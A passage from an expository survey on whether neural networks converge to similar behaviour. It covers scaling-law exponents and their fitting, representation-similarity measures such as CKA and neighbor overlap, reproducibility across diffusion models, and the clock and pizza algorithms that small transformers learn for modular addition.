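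Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, instead calculate $\alpha_D$ from the text. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-b}$, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text, roughly as $n^{-g}$. In a sample of $D$ tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about $D^{-1/2}$, so a model can learn to use context only up to a distance of about $D^{1/(2b)}$. If it quickly learns everything within that distance, the remaining loss falls as

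$$\big(D^{1/(2b)}\big)^{-g} = D^{-g/(2b)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha_D = \frac{g}{2b}.$$

The formula gives 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Transformers trained on each dataset had learning curves consistent with these values, although the formula was not fitted to those curves.

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may form a universality class whose exponents depend on the dataset. The measured $g$ was about the same for several kinds of model, which supports treating it as a property of the text. Their evidence that $\alpha_D$ differs between the two datasets is weaker. The predicted values differ by 0.044 and have uncertainties of 0.013 and 0.025, so the difference is only about 1.6 times its uncertainty. Even with the largest datasets, models could use context only a few tens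 of tokens back, so the theory remains untested over longer distances.

An exponent of 1/3 is about twice as large as these predictions. Liu and Gore suggest that the data control the exponent early in training and the softmax controls it later. How the loss floor is treated may also explain some of the gap. Cagnetta and colleagues line up their curves by multiplying the whole loss by $n^g$, which amounts to setting the floor to zero. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor can reduce a fitted exponent by more than half.

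Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers to predict random walks on a random graph, a task whose data contain no power laws. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents $\alpha_N$ of about 1.03 and $\alpha_D$ of about 0.75. They then trained two-layer transformers on ordinary text and on simpler and simpler imitations of it, ending with text in which each word depends only on the one before. Across these datasets, $\alpha_D$ stayed near 0.5, while $\alpha_N$ changed steadily.

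Liu and Gore's argument requires the next token to be nearly certain, but a walker on this graph typically has about 13 equally likely next steps, so the random walks are not a clear counterexample. The exponent of 0.5 for ordinary text is harder to reconcile with a universal 1/3.

### Changing the architecture or the optimizer

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) gives the broadest evidence that architecture matters little. It compares the losses of more than 6,000 saved models on different datasets. The transformer Llama and the attention-free Mamba had almost the same relation between these losses when they trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. Changing the training data altered the relation much more. But two architectures could share this relation even if one needed ten times as much computing power to reach any given loss, or if its loss fell with a different scaling exponent.

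Architecture seems to change the scaling exponents of networks that predict the forces between atoms. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compares designs with different amounts of built-in rotational symmetry and reports that their exponents for model size, data and compute clearly differ.

The evidence on optimizers conflicts even in simple models. Ramani and Jain (2026) studied regression on random features in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*. On data with a spectrum like that of language, the scaling exponent $\alpha_N$ was about 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.31 with natural gradient, which adjusts each step to the curvature. They leave open whether this difference carries over to large language models.

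Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, trained a single softmax layer to copy another. They divided its loss into a part due to the weights being too small and a part due to their pointing in the wrong direction. During a run, these parts fell with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33 under stochastic gradient descent, and 0.48 and 0.08 under Adam. When they chose the best learning rate and batch size for each amount of data, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 for both optimizers as the amount of data increased. Five other optimizers gave similar results. In this model, the choice of optimizer therefore changes how the loss falls within a run but is irrelevant to how the best runs scale with data.

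The exponents fitted to real language models vary widely. The table compares fits for the standard optimizer AdamW and the newer Muon, taken from *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) and *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025).

| Source | Optimizer | $\alpha_N$ | $\alpha_D$ | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkova and colleagues | AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 |
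| Volkova and colleagues | Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* | AdamW | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1.73 |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* | Muon | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.81 |

AdamW's $\alpha_N$ is three times as large in one source as in the other, a much bigger gap than the one between AdamW and Muon within either source. The second pair of fits implies that Muon will fall behind AdamW at 7 billion weights, but with 20 tokens per weight the predicted losses differ by only about 0.002, less than the typical error of either fit.

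Volkova and colleagues refitted their formula leaving out one run at a time, and found that the exponents and coefficients shifted together while the predicted curve hardly moved. They recommend giving all optimizers the same exponents and fitting only two multipliers for each optimizer, one for $N$ and one for $D$. This made their predictions for larger runs much more accurate, which is a good reason to use shared exponents in a forecast, but it doesn't show that the true exponents are equal.

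### How a small change in the floor hides a difference

Suppose two families have exponents of 0.30 and 0.34. When the networks become ten times larger, the reducible loss (the part above the floor) falls to $10^{-0.30}$, or 0.50, of its earlier value in one family and to 0.46 in the other. An experimenter measures only the total loss, so different floors can hide this gap. The table shows two laws that agree exactly at both ends of a tenfold range because their floors differ by 4 percent.

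| Relative size | $\alpha = 0.30$, floor 2.000 | $\alpha = 0.34$, floor 2.081 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 3.2 | 2.708 | 2.702 |
| 10 | 2.501 | 2.501 |
| 100 | 2.251 | 2.273 |
| 1,000 | 2.126 | 2.169 |

Within the tenfold range, the two laws differ by at most about 0.006. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* reports fits with typical errors of 0.003 and 0.005, so measurements of that quality could barely distinguish the laws. If the experimenter adds networks a hundred times larger than the smallest and adjusts the second law's floor so that the laws again match at both ends, the gap in the middle grows to 0.015. Each extra factor of ten in size therefore helps a great deal but is expensive.

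Published fits show the same sensitivity. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) assumes a floor of 1.55 and reports that a floor of 1.85 would mainly rescale the fitted exponent to about 0.3, in line with earlier work. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) sets the floor to zero because its range of compute is too narrow to determine one, and finds exponents of about 0.05 for all three of its optimizers. With a floor of 1.7, the same slope at its reference loss of 2.635 would give an exponent of about 0.14. The original analysis of the Chinchilla runs gave an $\alpha_D$ of 0.28, and a later one based on reconstructed data gave 0.37. Liu and Gore count both as close to 1/3.

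In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how tightly the data constrain such fits. For four published sets of models, they searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Better optimization would rule out some of these curves, but not all. In an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible score still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

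Corrections to scaling add another difficulty. The leading power law holds only for large enough networks, just as the exponents of a fluid hold only close to its critical point. Suppose that the reducible loss is

$$A\,N^{-1/3}\big(1 + b\,N^{-1/3}\big).$$

If the second term adds 20 percent to the loss at the sizes tested, the measured exponent will be about 0.39. If $b$ is negative and the term subtracts 20 percent, the exponent will be 0.25. Measured exponents could therefore differ considerably between two families in the same universality class, or agree between families in different classes. Shrinking this correction tenfold would take networks a thousand times larger. Peraza Coppola and colleagues used the renormalization group to derive such corrections for networks close to a Gaussian process.

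### From one family to a class of families

The power-law form is the most widely shared feature of these results, appearing across architectures, optimizers and kinds of data, including random walks. In nearly all of the experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues, a power law fitted with at least five times less squared error than an exponential curve. Whole loss curves agree across sizes, but so far only within a family that follows one training recipe. It is unsettled whether different families share exponents. The best evidence that they do comes from transformers trained on text and from the toy model of Lee and colleagues, while the force-field results are evidence against any exponent that holds for all architectures.

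Collapse within one family is not evidence that other families have the same exponents. Qiu and colleagues show why with the formula at the start of this section. With a constant learning rate and the best training length for each size, the rescaled curve is

$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-\alpha_D} + 1}{r + 1}, \qquad r = \frac{\alpha_N}{\alpha_D}.$$

The size $N$ has dropped out, so the curves within any family that obeys the formula collapse onto one another, whatever the exponents. At every size, the reducible loss after a tenth of training is 1.50 times its final value if both exponents are 0.3, and 2.08 times if both are 0.5. Each family would collapse perfectly, but onto a different curve. The equivalent in physics is comparing magnets of one kind in several sizes, whereas Guggenheim's curve brought together different substances. Qiu and colleagues found that different datasets, architectures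 and training methods gave different curves.

The same formula can be used for a better test. It no longer contains the coefficients $A$ and $B$ or $N$, so families that share both exponents should fall on one curve even if one of them learns much more efficiently. If Liu and Gore are right that both exponents are 1/3, the reducible loss after a tenth of training should be about 1.58 times its final value for every large language model trained in this way, whatever its data. If both exponents were 0.185, the ratio would be 1.27. Researchers would still need a good estimate of each family's floor, but they could use every point on the loss curves instead of only the final losses.

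## Evidence from similarity of internal representations

Two networks with the same loss may still encode their inputs differently, so researchers also compare representations directly. They can't do this unit by unit, because the fifth unit in one network's layer need not correspond to the fifth unit in another's, and the layers may differ in width. Most measures instead take the same set of inputs and compare which ones each network places close together and which it places far apart.

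### Two measures of similarity

Suppose we give the same $n$ inputs to both networks and record the activity of one layer in each. The first network's activities form a table $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and the second network's form a table $Y$. After subtracting the average of each column, centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|},$$

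where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotations of a representation and changes in its overall size, but not uneven stretching. If inputs vary equally along two directions in one network, and the other network stretches one of those directions tenfold, CKA is only 0.71, although a linear map could turn either representation exactly into the other. An older measure, canonical correlation analysis, ignores every invertible linear map and would give a perfect score.

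Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap uses less information. For each input $i$, we list the $k$ other inputs closest to it in each network, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and average the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{overlap}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

This ignores any change that leaves the lists the same, including large changes in the distances themselves.

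The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two networks have identical activations along 100 directions, each with variance 1, but one network also has a unit that outputs 300 for a random 1 percent of inputs and zero for the rest. With enough inputs, the neighbor overlap is about 0.98, but CKA is only about 0.01 because the extra unit accounts for about 90 percent of the variance in its network.

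### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues meant their hypothesis of a shared model of reality to cover networks trained with different data, objectives and even modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text). They named it after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the objects outside. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene.

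Their evidence, including the agreement among the more capable of 78 vision models, came mostly from neighbor overlap, since CKA had shown only a weak trend. To compare modalities, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbors matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. They also cited stitching experiments, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. Some of these hybrids work well, which suggests that their two halves have compatible representations.

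The agreement between images and text was modest in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one such pair of models on 1,024 captioned pictures, which means that each picture and its caption shared an average of about 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbors.

### How width and depth raise the score

A similarity score means little without its null baseline, the score the same measure gives unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for many measures this baseline depends on network size.

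Take two unrelated layers, each with $d$ independent units of variance 1. In a sample of $n$ inputs, the covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is not exactly zero, and its square averages about $1/n$. There are $d^2$ such pairs, so together they contribute about $d^2/n$ to the top of the CKA formula. The bottom is about $d + d^2/n$ in the same units, which gives

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

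The chance level for neighbor overlap is $k/(n-1)$ at any width. The table uses $n = 1{,}024$ and $k = 10$. It also shows how width inflates CKA when two representations are related, using a true value of 0.25, which is the CKA that an unlimited number of inputs would give.

| Width $d$ | CKA, unrelated | CKA, true value 0.25 | Neighbor overlap, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.0098 |
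| 512 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.0098 |

CKA could therefore rise steadily with network size even if the networks were equally similar at every size.

These figures are close to a worst case, because real layers concentrate their variance in a few directions. If the variance of the $k$-th direction is proportional to $1/k$, a layer 4,096 units wide has a chance level of about 0.045, the same as a layer with only 48 directions of equal variance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* likewise objects that trained representations are far from random tables. It suggests that wider networks may really be more alike, because they have room to keep the directions for different features closer to perpendicular. But when Gröger and colleagues compared real vision models that differed in width within each family, the correction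 for chance grew with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88). Width therefore does inflate CKA in practice, though usually by less than the figures in the table.

Depth adds a different distortion. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, this means taking the best of $M = L_A L_B$ comparisons. If the chance scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum is at most

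$$\mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. For independent Gaussian scores, the best of 144 comparisons (two 12-layer networks) lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2,304 (two 48-layer networks) about 3.4. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller.

### Shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep one network's table fixed and randomly reorder the rows of the other, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They use the same order for every layer, recompute all the scores and take the maximum again. After a few hundred shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that unrelated representations would exceed only 5 percent of the time, and rescale the real score $s$:

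$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.35 if the threshold is 0.07, but only 0.08 if the threshold is 0.35.

They then repeated the comparison of images and text on all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
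|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend largely disappears for measures of global geometry but survives for measures of local neighborhoods. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbors, but not the other way round. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern for video and text.

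All 204 pairs still scored above chance on CKA, so the global arrangements are related. But calibration removes most of the evidence that these arrangements become more alike as language models improve. It hardly affects neighbor overlap, because the chance level for that measure is only 0.0098 and, if the inputs are roughly independent, random variation around it is about 0.001.

### Ten neighbors among 15 million

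The ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 pictures are the closest 1 percent, which may not be very close. A vision model might match a photograph of a sports car with other vehicles only because the set contains no other sports cars. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set of candidate neighbors to 15 million. The overlap between images and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbors, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one, while the overlap between models of the same modality stayed stable. They also found that, among recent models, better language models no longer matched vision models much more closely than weaker ones did.

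They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details within each category differently. If they are right, even the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is coarse.

A simple calculation supports much of this. Suppose two networks sort $n$ inputs into the same $C$ equal categories but arrange the inputs within each category in unrelated ways. If each category contains more than $k$ inputs, the expected overlap is $kC/n$. About 14 categories would be enough to produce the original score of 0.135. But among 15 million inputs, 14 categories would give an overlap of only about 0.00001, far below the measured 0.008. So the networks must also agree on much finer distinctions for at least some inputs.

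### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA and neighbor overlap differ in both scale and their use of distance. CKA compares the whole arrangement of inputs using numerical distances or similarities, while neighbor overlap compares small regions using only the identity of the neighbors. To separate scale from distance, the paper uses a global measure that does not compare numerical distances. It builds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two networks' trees have in common.

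After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally rose with capability. You et al. conclude that relations among inputs converge globally as well as locally. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbors. This may explain why the tree measure and neighbor overlap rank the pairs almost identically (a correlation of 0.968), and it makes the tree measure weak evidence about global structure.

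Their results on distance are more informative. They reduced the credit for each shared neighbor or link according to how much the two networks disagreed about its length, using the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the distances after each network's are put on a common scale, and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. A 10 percent disagreement leaves a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost nothing at $\tau = 0.01$. At those three settings, neighbor overlap kept 86, 39 and 6 percent of its original value, and the tree measure kept 83, 35 and 6 percent. Some fall was inevitable, since any mismatch costs more under a stricter rule. But the rise with capability also flattened, so better models agree more about which inputs belong together without agreeing equally closely on how far apart they are.

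*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers a reason why neighborhoods can match across networks while distances differ. In its model, every input has a small set of attributes, such as "striped" or "animal", and a network represents the input as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute. The attributes are the same for all networks, but the directions and weights differ. If the directions within each network are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, two inputs with many attributes in common are close together in every network. The exact distance between them depends on the weights, so it can vary from network to network.

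To test the model, the researchers extracted sparse features, each active for only a few inputs, from 30 representations. These features usually agreed more than the original representations did, especially between images and text. For single English words, agreement between language models and text-embedding models also rose with the word's frequency, $f$. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, as expected if the networks were estimating the same thing from limited data.

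This is closer to a universality result than a high score would be, because it shows that a difference between networks shrinks predictably. The evidence would be even stronger if extrapolating to unlimited data gave perfect agreement, because any remaining gap would have to come from something other than a shortage of examples.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling shows whether two representations are related, but not whether learning made them so. Comparisons with untrained networks address that question, but their results conflict:

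| Source | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang, 14 language models | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Same | Neighbor overlap, $k = 5$ | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, one pair of language models | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Same | Neighbor overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Usama and Chang infer that training makes the internal representations of language models less similar to each other. Width alone can't explain the high similarity they measured before training, because the chance level for neighbor overlap in their experiment is only 0.006. But high similarity before training isn't surprising, because the kernel of a wide random network depends on its architecture and hardly at all on the random seed.

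For the pair of models in the lower rows, CKA and neighbor overlap give opposite results. The study attributes the trained models' tiny CKA to a few units with enormous activity, like the unit that outputs 300 in the earlier example. Such units may also have lowered the CKA that Usama and Chang measured in trained models, but they would less easily explain why neighbor overlap also fell.

For vision models, by contrast, *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained models agreed 30 to 100 times more than their untrained counterparts. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also found almost no agreement for untrained networks. Mahner, Lam and colleagues described how each of 162 vision models groups 22,248 photographs using 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for animals or one that is high for food, and then looked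 for each dimension in all the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the dimensions of the trained models scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave about 0.84.

An untrained baseline therefore doesn't carry over from one kind of network or measure to another. Calibrating by shuffling can't replace it, because shuffling removes the agreement that comes from architecture as well as from learning.

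### Moving activations between models

If two models have the same representation, one should be able to use the other's. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* tested this with four small and medium-sized models. It first trained a network to translate one model's activity into another's, then checked whether the translated activity for a new question was closer to the second model's activity for that question than to its activity for 19 others. For three pairs of models that generate text from left to right, this happened 45 to 50 percent of the time, where chance was 5 percent. When the target was FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions, the success rate was exactly 5 percent.

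The experimenter then inserted the translated activity into the target model while it was generating text, and checked whether the output resembled the original question more than it resembled the other candidates. This worked in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and in none when the inserted activity came from a different question. For the two pairs with Mistral as the target, it never worked in 30 trials, although translation had succeeded about as often as for the other pair. With 30 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, so a weak effect is possible. Even the successful outputs resembled the original question only loosely. For example, after receiving the activity for a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

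Usama and Chang found a similar gap between the information models share and the information they use. In each model, they identified the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict whether the answer would be correct. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A classifier trained on one model was 66 percent accurate at predicting whether another model's answer would be correct, slightly better than the 62.9 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the classifier relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of the models' answers.

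### Differences that a measure ignores

*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) makes the universality claim that training, architecture and modality appear to have "minimal influence on the final representation." A high similarity score can't establish this alone, because the measure may ignore differences that these factors cause. For example, two networks could have perfect neighbor overlap even if every distance differed between them, so neighbor overlap can't show whether architecture affects distances.

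Each difference that a measure ignores needs its own justification. There is a good reason to ignore rotations, since the next layer starts with a linear map that can undo them. The next layer can also undo uneven stretching, but gradient descent learns more slowly along the directions that have shrunk, so stretching could affect any further training. Ignoring distances and comparing only lists of neighbors is harder to justify, because the next layer works with the activities themselves. Physicists also ignore differences when they rescale the magnetization curves of different magnets, but they can use the renormalization group to work out which constants can vary between magnets and which features of the curve must stay the same. The model of shared attributes is a first attempt at a similar theory for networks.

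Mahner and colleagues come closer to testing the claim. In a sample that included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, they found that neither architecture, objective, training data nor size explained which dimensions were widely shared. This is encouraging, but failing to find an effect doesn't show how large the effect could still be. The dimensions specific to one model also contributed as much to its overall similarity structure as the shared ones did, so a theory of the shared dimensions would leave much of each representation unexplained.

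A better test would train different architectures on the same data with the same objective, then compare the similarity between architectures with the similarity between two seeds of one architecture. Suppose two transformers trained from different seeds have a calibrated similarity score of 0.80 at every width. If a transformer and a convolutional network score 0.60 at width 256, 0.70 at 1,024 and 0.75 at 4,096, their gap from 0.80 halves each time the width quadruples, as it should if architecture is irrelevant to what the measure records. If their score stays at 0.60, architecture matters at every width tested, even though 0.60 is far above chance.

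## Evidence from outputs, circuits and repeated training runs

Neural networks that behave alike may work differently inside, which is a case of multiple realizability. Similarly, two programs can return the same sorted list even though one inserts items one at a time and the other merges shorter lists. Researchers can check whether networks work differently by comparing their outputs on unfamiliar inputs and by examining their internal mechanisms.

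### Same noise, same picture

If a diffusion model adds no randomness as it removes noise, the starting noise determines the picture it produces. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave the same noise to seven models trained on a standard set of small color photographs. The models differed in architecture, training procedure and sampling method. The researchers used a separate network, built to detect copied images, to check whether the pictures matched. Even the least similar pair of models produced matching pictures for about 70 percent of 10,000 noise samples.

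Models trained on very few images also agree, but only because they memorize the same images. As the training set grows, the models agree less, then agree again once they produce images that are not in the training set.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained convolutional networks and transformers on two sets of 30,000 faces with no image in common, and the same noise still gave similar pictures. To find out why, they calculated what the best linear model would produce. Such a model uses only the mean and covariance of the training images. If the images have mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\lambda_k$ along some direction $k$, and the starting noise is strong, the model produces

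$$x_k = \mu_k + \sqrt{\lambda_k}\, z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the noise along that direction in units of its standard deviation. Nothing in the formula depends on the architecture. If the data were Gaussian, an estimate of $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ from 30,000 images would typically be off by only 0.4 percent, so two separate sets of faces would give nearly the same picture. The linear model's pictures resemble those of the trained networks. When Wang and colleagues deliberately split the faces so that their means or variances differed, the networks agreed much less.

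A common cause in the data therefore explains much of the agreement. The training objective also matters, because it has a single best answer for every noisy image. The objective for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, does not. Rotating a GAN's noise changes which picture each noise sample produces without changing the collection of pictures. Two GANs could therefore generate the same set of faces but produce a different face from every noise sample, and Zhang and colleagues found that GANs lack this kind of agreement.

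But a single optimum can't fully explain the similarity, because the exact optimum for a finite training set is to reproduce the training images. Models that produce similar new pictures must all fall short of it in a similar way. Simon and colleagues infer that the architectures have similar inductive biases, meaning they favor similar solutions. They cite theories that accurately predict diffusion models' outputs by assuming a preference for local patterns.

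The agreement is weaker for fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compares pairs of models trained on separate images. When little noise remained, models trained on at most 1,000 images changed the picture in almost unrelated directions. With at least 10,000 images, the cosine similarity between those directions stayed above about 0.55, where 1 means identical. Architecture also mattered again when Zhang and colleagues used diffusion models to fill in missing parts of images. Convolutional networks still agreed with one another, but much less with transformers.

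### Equal scores, different answers

In 2019 Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their random choices, and all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. On pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

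Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated or otherwise altered ones. The standard test did not determine how the classifiers would behave on unusual inputs. Similarly, a network that relies on shared words and one that relies on grammar can agree on most ordinary sentence pairs.

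The PolyPythias language models, trained from different random seeds, were mostly consistent in their training dynamics and linguistic representations. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because models that agree on standard benchmarks may still behave differently on inputs chosen to distinguish between rival rules.

Fu and colleagues found a sharper split between seeds when they trained transformers on sums small enough for each number to be a single token. With the AdamW optimizer, the network from one seed eventually learned to add combinations of numbers that were not in its training data, while the network from the other seed never did. Because no sum exceeded 999, the examples would have been the same if the numbers wrapped around at 1,000 or at 1,111. The task therefore did not favor any particular period, and the networks did not converge on the same one.

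### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is the standard test of whether networks learn the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. People do the same with 12 when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

Many of these networks place the numbers on a circle, with number $a$ at

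$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/59.$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

In the clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, the network multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, using the identity

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

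The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

so its direction gives half the angle of the sum, though it may point the opposite way. The next layer doubles the angle, which removes this ambiguity, and each answer gets the score

$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is small when $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by combining circles. One pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4 percent when they kept three.

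The clock and pizza algorithms both reach perfect accuracy. To find out what determines which one a transformer learns, Zhong and colleagues varied how much of its learned attention it could use, from none (every input gets equal weight) to all of it. Networks with little learned attention mostly used the pizza algorithm, and those with more used the clock. Wider networks switched at a higher level of learned attention. By their account, one ordinary design setting could affect which algorithm a network learns, even when its answers stay the same.

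*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including the one by Zhong and colleagues. But in that study, only 34 percent of the accurate one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers passed the test for circular embeddings. The test was strict, so some of the models that failed may have had nearly circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

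### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and 13. A remainder of 3 for 7 and 10 for 13 leaves only the number 10. Since 59 is prime, it has no such factors, but each frequency can still narrow the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle. Adding the scores from $m$ frequencies gives

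$$h(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\frac{2\pi f_i(c-a-b)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. At the correct answer every term is 1, while at a wrong answer the terms partly cancel.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough. For $n = 59$, their bound shows that five random frequencies give the correct answer a lead of at least 10 percent of its own score, with 90 percent probability. For $n = 5{,}900$, nine are enough. In experiments with many moduli, the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

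Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not arise naturally in these networks. They found that the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R).$$

If $\phi_L = \phi_R$ for every neuron, all the information lies in the sum of the two points, which fills a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the neurons keep the two circles separate and form a torus in four dimensions. The supposed clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, formed the same disc as the pizza networks. A simpler network that receives the two embeddings side by side formed the torus.

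This is strong evidence that attention does not multiply the coordinates before the first layer, although the original account of the clock required it to. It is weaker evidence that the networks work alike from start to finish. Zhong and colleagues' two example networks differed greatly in how much the score of the correct answer depended on the distance between $a$ and $b$, so they must process the disc differently later on. Even the doubling step needs explaining, because Zhong and colleagues established it by checking inputs and outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the internal workings of that step as numerical integration, in which each of many neurons contributes one point of a curve.

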